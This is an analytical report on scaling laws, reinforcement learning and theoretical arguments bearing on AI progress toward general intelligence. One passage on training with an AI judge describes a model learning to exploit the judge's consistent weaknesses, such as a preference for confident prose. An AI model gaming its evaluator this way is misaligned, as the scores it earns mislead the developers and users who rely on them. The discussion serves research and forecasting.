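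Researchers are still improving the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that lets the effects of model size and data interact. On one full set of runs, its error for larger models was about a third of the Hoffmann formula's, though their errors were nearly equal on the most distant extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune each run rigorously, which suggests that some earlier failures came from careless experiments.

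These disputes are about how steeply loss falls and what minimum it approaches, and none of these studies found a size at which loss stopped falling. But the largest Delphi run used 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of what DeepMind used to train Gopher before 2022. Applying such results to a frontier model of 2030 means extrapolating over a far larger range than any of these experiments covered.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

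A language model's usefulness depends on the tasks it can do, which its loss does not measure directly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. GPT-3 models, for instance, scored close to zero at three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, and then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

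Results on the Word in Context test bear on whether AI progress needs new foundations. The test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, an ordinary left-to-right model, with about eight times the compute, and it did better than chance. The developers' explanation was reasonable but wrong, since more scale was enough to improve the result.

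In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many sudden jumps in test performance come from how researchers score the tests. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement. For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the grader gives credit only for a correct final answer. The score is then p^10. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score rises from 0.1 to 35 to 90 per cent.

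*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested nineteen models on multi-step reasoning in Korean. Scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, then rose suddenly. Yet a straight line fitted to the smaller models accurately predicted how the larger ones did on every intermediate step. It failed only on the last step, a simple division, probably because errors from the earlier steps had accumulated.

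Wei and colleagues had anticipated this explanation but thought it incomplete. They had found that loss on six emergent tasks improved while scores were still flat, but some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a series of correct steps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, raises another difficulty, citing evidence that two models can predict text equally well and still differ dramatically in their abilities.

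Chance also affects whether a capability seems to emerge suddenly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. At many model sizes, the copies split into a group that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and a group that could not. Depending on the seeds chosen, performance could rise smoothly with model size or jump suddenly. Since a company trains its largest model only once, an apparent breakthrough at the frontier could be partly due to chance.

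The scoring argument shows that a test score can jump without any sudden change inside the model. This is less reassuring for forecasters, because many useful tasks are graded only on the final answer. Gradual improvement on the individual steps helps forecasters only if they measured it beforehand and know how many steps the task has.

### Predicting test scores from compute

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores improve in a regular way as loss falls. They found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 per cent) of 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, got worse, or rose and fell. Small changes in the set-up could also alter the pattern. Scores on one question-answering test followed an irregular curve in one laboratory's experiments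 but a smooth one in another's, where details such as the number of answer choices differed.

Five months later, a team at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted scores directly from compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α,

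where Q is the share of correct answers, after a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. It naturally produces a slow start followed by a faster rise. If α were 0.2, for example, successive tenfold increases in compute would take a score from 1 per cent to 5, 16, 31 and 48.

Researchers ran 130 experiments, fitted a formula to the runs that used less compute, and used it to predict scores on twelve tests for models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

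The two findings are more compatible than they look. Krajewski and colleagues kept the recipe and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, whereas Lourie and colleagues drew on models trained on several bodies of text. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fit. Their formula can project how a score will rise once a model has begun to learn a task, but they did not test whether it can predict when learning will begin, which is the hard part of forecasting an emergent ability.

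A formula may not suit tasks where performance plateaus or gets worse with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of public models to predict their later scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

Scaling experiments have made scores on known tests fairly predictable over modest increases in compute. But most of these tests are short questions with fixed answers. Forecasting AGI requires predicting how models will perform on messy work that takes months, and nobody has a comparable set of small experiments for that.

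### Training when text is scarce

All the curves so far assume that the model sees new text throughout training. Good text is finite, so researchers have also tested what happens when it runs short. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text several times helps, with diminishing returns, and that scaling laws still hold. Adding computer code to the training text allowed a further doubling of the data.

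They modified the Hoffmann formula by replacing D with an effective amount of data. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains it, each pass over the text is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the pass before. With U unique tokens and R passes, the effective data are

D′ = U × (1 − (1 − δ)^R) / δ.

If δ were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, four passes would be worth 3.4 times the original text, ten passes would be worth 6.5 times, and no number of passes would be worth more than ten times.

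*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) studies how low the loss can get when the amount of text is fixed but compute is unlimited. Enlarging the model and repeating the data eventually raises the loss on new text, because the model memorises its training text. The Hoffmann formula cannot represent this, since its predicted loss always falls as N grows. Weight decay, an old technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training, fixed the problem when applied at about 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily towards a limit as model size increased.

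Ensembles, which average the predictions of several models that differ only in their random seed, had an even lower limit. With 200 million tokens, the best combination of these methods had a projected limit that the baseline would have needed about five times as much text to match. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) follows up with a scaling law for ensembles, which predicted the results of higher-compute runs better than two alternative formulas did.

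All of this counts as refinement under this report's test for new foundations. Developers can partly make up for a data shortage with more compute and decades-old methods. Halving the reducible loss required 6.7 times as much text, so a fivefold gain in data efficiency would achieve most of one such halving, but only once, and only if the gain carried over from 200 million tokens to the trillions that companies use. The researchers' scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but those predictions are extrapolations too.

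### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Frontier models are much larger than the models in these experiments, but companies change the data, architecture and post-training along with the compute, and publish little about any of these. Comparing their releases therefore does not isolate the effect of scaling up pretraining.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far, in February 2025. OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length, so it comes closest to isolating the effect of a larger pretraining run. It answered factual questions better than GPT-4o but was worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a cheaper model trained to reason. Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs no longer worked.

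That conclusion goes too far. Outsiders commonly assume that GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute. If so, the corrected Hoffmann formula would predict that the reducible loss fell by about a third, and one might expect that to produce roughly the modest all-round improvement that GPT-4.5 showed. The release does suggest that reinforcement learning was by then a much more efficient way to improve performance in mathematics.

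GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in September that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not disclosed either figure. If the estimate is right, total training compute alone is a poor predictor of which model is better. A larger pretraining run might still have improved GPT-5, since OpenAI may have forgone one because it had a better use for its chips that year.

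Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in 2026, is the main evidence that larger pretraining runs still improve models when developers combine them with the newer methods. Commentators often attribute its lead over earlier models to a larger pretraining run. But they are also inferring this from outside, and their inference is weaker than Epoch AI's estimate about GPT-5, because better data or more reinforcement learning could have produced the same lead.

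A company could settle much of this by publishing its forecasts from small training runs alongside the large run's results. OpenAI did this in part for GPT-4. It predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, as Krajewski and colleagues recount. With the same information about GPT-4.5 and Mythos, outsiders could check whether either model performed worse than forecast.

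## Scaling experiments on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In RL on checkable problems, a model learns from its own attempts, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. According to 80,000 Hours, RL now uses most training compute. A forecast for 2035 therefore depends heavily on how much models will improve with more RL, and researchers have far fewer scaling experiments for RL than for pretraining.

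### One round of training

Suppose a maths problem has the answer 42. The model writes sixteen solutions, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. A short program compares each final answer with 42 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training software then makes the successful solutions more probable and the failed ones less so. The basic update, called the policy gradient, is

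θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x).

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, x is the problem, y is one solution, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model would write that solution. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest, and η is the step size. The reward is r, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of the sixteen attempts. If four attempts succeed, b is 0.25, so the update raises the probability of each correct solution with weight 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong one with weight 0.25. If all sixteen fail, every r − b is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

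This basic form reinforces every token of a successful solution equally, including any wrong turns that the model later corrected. In pretraining, the model gets a separate correction for each token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, roughly estimates the difference. Late in pretraining, each token still carries about 3 bits of information that the model could not have predicted, so 10,000 tokens carry about 30,000 bits. A model that writes a 10,000-token solution and learns only whether it passed or failed gets at most one bit. On agent tasks that run to a million tokens, the gap is a hundred times larger.

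As Ord points out, these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Some bits are also worth more than others. Learning whether a program works is more useful than learning the exact wording of hasty forum comments, which makes up much of the information in pretraining.

The information in a pass-or-fail reward also depends on how often the model succeeds. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast compares two kinds of feedback for a model that gets an answer right with probability p. Showing the model the right answer conveys −log₂ p bits, while telling it only whether it passed conveys an average of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. At p = 0.5 both equal one bit, but at p = 0.001 they are about 10 bits and 0.01 bits. RL therefore teaches almost nothing to a model that nearly always fails. It needs a well-pretrained model and problems that are hard for that model but that it can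 sometimes solve.

### Curves with a ceiling

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) to test whether RL scales predictably. They took about 53,000 maths problems, held back 1,000, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the rest. Every hundred training steps, the model attempted each held-back problem sixteen times, and they recorded the share it got right. They compared design choices in runs of up to 16,000 GPU-hours, combined the best into one recipe, and ran that for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of this long run closely predicted the second half.

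The curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the pass rate nears A.

The power law that works for pretraining loss predicted RL results poorly. Like the S-shaped curve, it can level off, but it has no slow start, so researchers must discard the early part of a run before fitting it, and RL runs provide few measurements even before that. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the power law to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100 per cent. When they dropped the first few thousand hours, the prediction fell to 74 per cent. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5 per cent both times,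 and the actual run levelled off at about 65 per cent.

This ceiling depends on the training setup and is not a limit on RL in general. The equation assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and changing the recipe moved the ceiling. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in an early version. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it, although learning was slower at first. A much larger model outperformed the small one with a sixth of the RL compute, so a bigger pretraining run and more RL appear to be complementary. Many other popular adjustments barely changed the ceiling and only helped the model reach it sooner.

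Khatri and colleagues extrapolated to at most about three times the compute used for fitting, and over such a short range the data can be consistent with quite different long-run trends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two RL runs with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which, unlike the curve, has no ceiling. The fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they trained for nearly twice as long, the run on maths alone kept closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off.

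How well a scaling trend extrapolates also depends on the measure. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and found that average scores extrapolated badly. Elo ratings, computed from how often one agent outscored another on the same version of the game, worked better. In Craftax, a survival game, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points, and the trend held for a run that used a hundred times as much compute as the largest hyperparameter searches that had guided it. These were small networks rather than language models, and the researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. But the measure matters for language models too, because a pass rate must flatten as it approaches 100 per cent, even if the model keeps improving at harder problems.

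### What RL adds to the base model

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1 per cent and k = 100, that is about 63 per cent. This helps a programmer who can run the code, or a mathematician with a proof checker, because they can check each attempt. Someone who cannot recognise the right answer has to pick one of the hundred at random and will still be right 1 per cent of the time.

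Researchers call this measure pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* to ask whether RL teaches a model anything new. They compared open models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

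An invented example shows how RL can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt but lower it over many attempts. A base model solves problem A 50 per cent of the time and problem B 1 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves A 95 per cent of the time and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, its success rate on a single attempt rises from about 25 to 47 per cent, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in a hundred attempts falls from about 82 to 50 per cent.

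Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it ever got right, and for 24 of the 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. They concluded that RL had made the model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. A distilled model, trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, did better than the base model however many attempts they allowed.

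Later experiments have weakened the general claim. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and reported in 2025 that this much longer training uncovered new strategies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised scores at both 1 and 256 attempts for three families of models. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies RL. The new reasoning therefore came at least partly from the teacher, which fits what Yue and colleagues said about distillation.

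In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, RL most often raised the score on one attempt and lowered it on 1,024, especially in mathematics. On a puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model hardly ever solved, RL raised both scores, from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent on 1,024. Across 240 questions, RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's sixteen attempts at the same question. This is weak evidence that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts has an 85 per cent chance of being missing from any sixteen. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, RL can produce both patterns of scores just by changing how often the learner picks each existing strategy.

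Part of the dispute is about what "new" means. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with enough attempts it could produce any proof. If RL raises a solution's chance from one in a thousand to one in two, the user has gained an ability for practical purposes, whatever was latent in the base model. For 2035, it matters more whether RL can do this repeatedly, using solutions that have become common to find ones that were once hopelessly rare. The experiments of Yue and colleagues provide little evidence on this, because they used small models and modest amounts of RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) asserts that scaled-up RL has already made some tasks possible, such as long software tasks, that the earlier model could not have done with any amount of inference compute.

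### The price of longer reasoning

A model can use its inference compute on one long attempt, in which it tests ideas, finds mistakes and backtracks, instead of on many separate attempts. In OpenAI's early results for o1, accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the thinking time was multiplied by a fixed factor. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that most of the benefit of RL has come from enabling this longer reasoning. In the case he examined, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from letting the model use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

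Ord then compared scaling inference compute with scaling RL compute, using OpenAI's charts for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in inference compute. He estimates that matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which took about a hundred times more pretraining compute, would require a millionfold increase in RL compute.

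The early gains were cheap because spending on RL started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total training bill by 9 per cent. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point and that the other leading companies were close to it.

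Epoch AI replied that the evidence for the slope is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis, so Ord had to infer the scale, and the chart had only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with a standard one, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one.

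Ord's point about budgets still holds despite this objection. RL already makes up most of training compute, so it can no longer grow much faster than the total, and 80,000 Hours accepts this. But his further conclusion, that developers may no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence, looks premature. In August 2025, 80,000 Hours forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had saturated the benchmark by September. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this progress came from additional RL and how much from better algorithms, larger base models or longer thinking.

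Scaling inference raises the cost of every answer. A company spreads the cost of training over all its users, but using 30 times as many tokens per answer makes each answer cost roughly 30 times as much. Epoch AI accepts that this makes the newest abilities expensive, but argues that they don't stay expensive. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. But small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so costs may fall more slowly in practice.

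Some of the saving comes from training models on the results of long reasoning. A developer has a model attempt 100,000 maths problems, keeps the solutions that a program confirms are correct, and trains the next model on them. An answer that once took a hundred attempts may then take one or two. The next model can solve harder problems, and those solutions become new training data, which also eases the shortage of human text. The method depends on the checking program, because without it the developer would also train the next model on its predecessor's mistakes.

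### From checkable to uncheckable work

Most professional work has no program that can check the results. Nobody can run a quick test on a business strategy, a legal argument or the choice of a research topic, and the outcome may take years to appear. If skill at mathematics and programming carries over to this kind of work, RL could go most of the way to AGI. If it doesn't, the same methods could produce superhuman mathematicians and programmers that remain mediocre at much else.

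Ord expects the gains from RL to be narrow. He points out that DeepMind's early RL systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Pretraining gave language models their breadth because it covered every topic people write about, and he suspects that RL provides too little information to do the same. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay adds a possible mechanism. A shortcut that suits one type of problem appears often among a model's attempts, so RL strengthens it. The more general habit of stepping back to think rarely appears, so it gradually disappears. This could explain why models that win programming contests leave obvious bugs in ordinary code.

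However, 80,000 Hours reports that o1 improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it for that. Cheng and colleagues also describe several fairly encouraging experiments from 2025. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues found that in arithmetic and navigation tasks, RL generalized to unfamiliar rules and images better than training on worked examples did. Maggie Huan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics improved performance in other fields and damaged existing skills less than training on worked examples did. A third team found that the amount of transfer depended on the field and the difficulty of the tasks.

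Cheng and colleagues trained Alibaba's 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on the 48,000 maths problems that Huan and colleagues had used. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many tests in other areas one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming but not better in general. Forecasts made from the first part of training were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. The researchers' explanation is that RL favours whichever strategies worked on the training problems, which helps on new tasks that need those strategies and hurts on tasks that need others.

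Both models are small by 2026 standards, and companies train on a far wider range of tasks, so frontier models may transfer better. A more basic limitation is that programming and planning tests also have answer keys, so these experiments mostly measure transfer from one checkable field to another. They don't show whether RL on mathematics makes a model better at judging which research topic is worth a year's work.

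Developers can also apply RL to such work directly, with another AI model as the judge. 80,000 Hours argues that this should work, though more slowly and at greater cost, because recognising a good strategy is easier than devising one. But a judge's errors matter most where good answers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are good, and the judge approves all of those along with 5 per cent of the bad ones. Then about five in six approved answers are bad, and RL reinforces them too. More compute would average out random errors, but if the judge has a consistent weakness, such as a preference for confident prose, further training will teach the model to exploit it.

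## Mathematical arguments about what learned predictors can do

Experiments cover only the amounts of compute that researchers have tried. A mathematical result can cover models of every size, as long as its assumptions hold for the systems that companies build. Both sides of the debate have such results, and two checks help in judging them. An argument that prediction leads to general intelligence leaves something out if it works equally well for the n-gram models of 2007, because those stalled. If an argument that machines must fail would also show that people cannot think, at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

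### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a language model. The sender can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens long ones, and the receiver can use the same model to decode them. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that the best code for a text x takes about

−log₂ P(x) bits,

where P(x) is the probability that the model gives the text. Divided by the number of tokens, this is the pretraining loss in different units. Training a model to lower its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) points out. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.97 comes to about 2.8 bits per token, while four characters of plain text, roughly one token, take up 32 bits.

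People connected compression with intelligence long before today's models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Shannon to the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress Wikipedia that started in 2006. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models compress data other than text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a format designed for images. It compressed recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for FLAC, which is designed for audio.

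Those figures exclude the model itself, which takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) argues that the model's size becomes negligible when it compresses enough data. The result is still surprising because a model that had only memorised English phrases would be useless for compressing sound. Chinchilla must have learned general ways of finding regularities in a sequence.

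A model can compress its data better if it finds the process that produced them. Suppose a text contains many sums of four-digit numbers, such as "3,482 + 5,917 = 9,399". A table of the answers for all 81 million ordered pairs would fill more than 100 megabytes, whereas the rule for addition takes a few lines. A model that has learned the rule can also predict sums it never saw in training. The same is true of physical processes. A model can predict tide tables fairly well by copying last month's pattern, but it will do better if it represents the positions of the moon and the sun.

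Even with this incentive, a model may not learn what a decision-maker needs to know. Suppose hospitals give a certain drug mostly to their sickest patients. A model that predicts hospital records perfectly will correctly forecast more deaths among patients on the drug, but a doctor needs to know what would happen if she prescribed it, and the records may not contain the answer. Genewein and colleagues note that observations of other people's behaviour can lack this causal information. A model can get it from reports of experiments, or by acting and seeing what happens. Learning by acting is one reason to expect RL to add something that pretraining cannot.

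The incentive also weakens as the model approaches the irreducible loss, which *Know Your Limits* (2025) calls the entropy intrinsic to language. Near that limit, a deep insight into the world may lower the average loss about as much as a slightly better guess about punctuation.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computer program that could have generated the data. It gives a program of ℓ bits a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so short programs start with much more weight than long ones. As data arrive, it shifts weight to the programs that predicted them well. Its forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

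One can prove that this works in two lines. Let μ be the true process, and suppose a program of ℓ bits computes its probabilities. The average M includes that program with weight 2^−ℓ, so for any data x,

M(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ μ(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μ(x) + ℓ.

Solomonoff's predictor thus uses at most ℓ more bits to encode the data than a predictor that uses the true process from the start. If the true process can be described in a million bits, the total number of extra bits is at most a million, whether the data contain a thousand tokens or a trillion.

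The theorem assumes only that some program describes the process. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that physical processes are computable, though Roger Penrose is among those who disagree. Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's coauthors, extended the theory to an agent called AIXI, which uses such a predictor to plan its actions. No other agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily, though others can do better in a particular environment.

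No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, because some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. Computable approximations exist, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues see pretraining as a practical approximation, because training a large network to minimise its loss on varied data is also a search for a short description of that data. They write that pretraining could in principle reach Solomonoff's ideal if the network can express the right programs and the optimiser can find them. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

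The argument depends mostly on the two conditions. An n-gram model never gets close to Solomonoff's predictor, because a table of counts cannot express most programs, even though its loss also falls as its training text grows and one could describe it as an approximation too. So the theory is good evidence that predicting the next token is not the obstacle to general intelligence, but it leaves open whether a transformer trained by small adjustments to its parameters will find the programs that matter.

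### Why loss might follow a power law

Knowing why loss falls as a power law would help researchers predict when it will stop falling. One explanation starts from the geometry of the data. A film of a door swinging open may have a million pixels per frame, but only the angle of the door changes, so the frames lie along a one-dimensional curve. More generally, data recorded as many numbers may vary in only d independent ways, and researchers call d the dimension of the data manifold.

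Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network in effect fills in the gaps between known points on this manifold. If s is the distance between neighbouring points, a straight line drawn between them misses a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s². The loss grows with the square of that error, or s⁴. Halving s in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many points, so with D points s is proportional to D^(−1/d), and

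excess loss ∝ D^(−4/d).

The same reasoning applies to parameters, which limit how many small regions the network can treat separately. With d = 8, halving the spacing takes 256 times as much data and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues, extends this into a theory with four regimes, because data and model size can each be "resolution-limited" or "variance-limited". In the resolution-limited case, the exponent depends on d as above. In the variance-limited case, the network can already represent the pattern, and the remaining excess error comes from random fluctuations that shrink in inverse proportion to the resource (an exponent of 1). *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) used these regimes to diagnose the MIST family of chemistry models. The exponent for model size was about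 1, which suggests that the models were large enough. The exponent for data was about 0.54, which implies roughly seven dimensions, and the likely bottleneck was how well the data covered the range of molecules.

The theory is harder to believe for language. The corrected Hoffmann exponents imply a dimension of about 11, which seems very low given how much writing varies. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for model size implies about 53. Text also consists of separate symbols, so it is unclear what a smooth curve between two sentences would be.

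Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume instead that a network learns separate skills, which they call quanta, and learns the most frequently used ones first. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed for a share of tokens

p_k = c k^−(1+α),

and each missing skill adds the same loss, Δ, to the tokens that need it. After the network has learned n skills, the excess loss is

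Δ (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ Δc ∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+α) dk = (Δc/α) n^−α.

If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, so the excess loss falls as N^−α. For data, suppose the network needs m examples to learn a skill. With D tokens, it learns every skill for which D × p_k is at least m. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)).

Under this account, abilities can appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly, because each skill is learned abruptly but the loss averages over thousands of them. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data. They also automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law with the expected exponent. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites later work by Kangaslahti and colleagues,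 who measured a language model's loss separately on groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

The formulas also predict that if the exponent for model size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(1+α). The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally reported fit this reasonably well. Their exponent of 0.34 for model size implies 0.25 for data, and they reported 0.28. The corrected constants fit badly, since an exponent of 0.35 for model size implies 0.26 for data, and the corrected value is 0.37.

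*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival "Domino model", in which a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace. It predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps, which is closer to the published results. But both models fail if the frequency of the kth most common skill is exactly proportional to 1/k, as is roughly true of words, because the predicted exponent is then zero and loss should hardly improve with scale.

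Neither the geometric account nor the skills account implies a size at which scaling stops working. On the geometric account, loss keeps falling towards its floor as long as new data fill in the same region, but the theory does not imply good answers outside that region. On the skills account, the network does not learn skills that are too rare in its data. If a skill comes up once in a trillion tokens and takes a thousand examples to learn, the network needs 10^15 tokens of ordinary text to learn it. A developer who knows what the skill is can make it more common in training by writing exercises for it or rewarding it in RL. The network would be last to learn the skills that no one thinks to train and that rarely show up in text.

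### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun has long argued that models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong on long answers. If each step is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds about 12 per cent of the time if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and about 82 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable.

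By the same formula, each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times longer. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time per step has an even chance of finishing about 7 steps. At 99 per cent it has an even chance of finishing 69, and at 99.9 per cent, 693.

But the argument holds only if mistakes go unnoticed or noticing them does not help. The table shows how checking and retrying steps affects a 20-step task at 90 per cent reliability.

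| What the system does after a mistake | Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 90% | 12% |
| Always notices, and retries once | 99% | 82% |
| Always notices, and retries up to twice | 99.9% | 98% |
| Notices 80% of mistakes, and retries until it sees none | 97.8% | 64% |
| Always notices and keeps retrying, but half of its mistakes recur every time | 95% | 36% |

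The last two rows are the realistic ones, because an agent misses some of its mistakes even in programming and more in work that is hard to check. Retrying also helps little when a mistake comes from a misunderstanding, because the system will probably misunderstand again.

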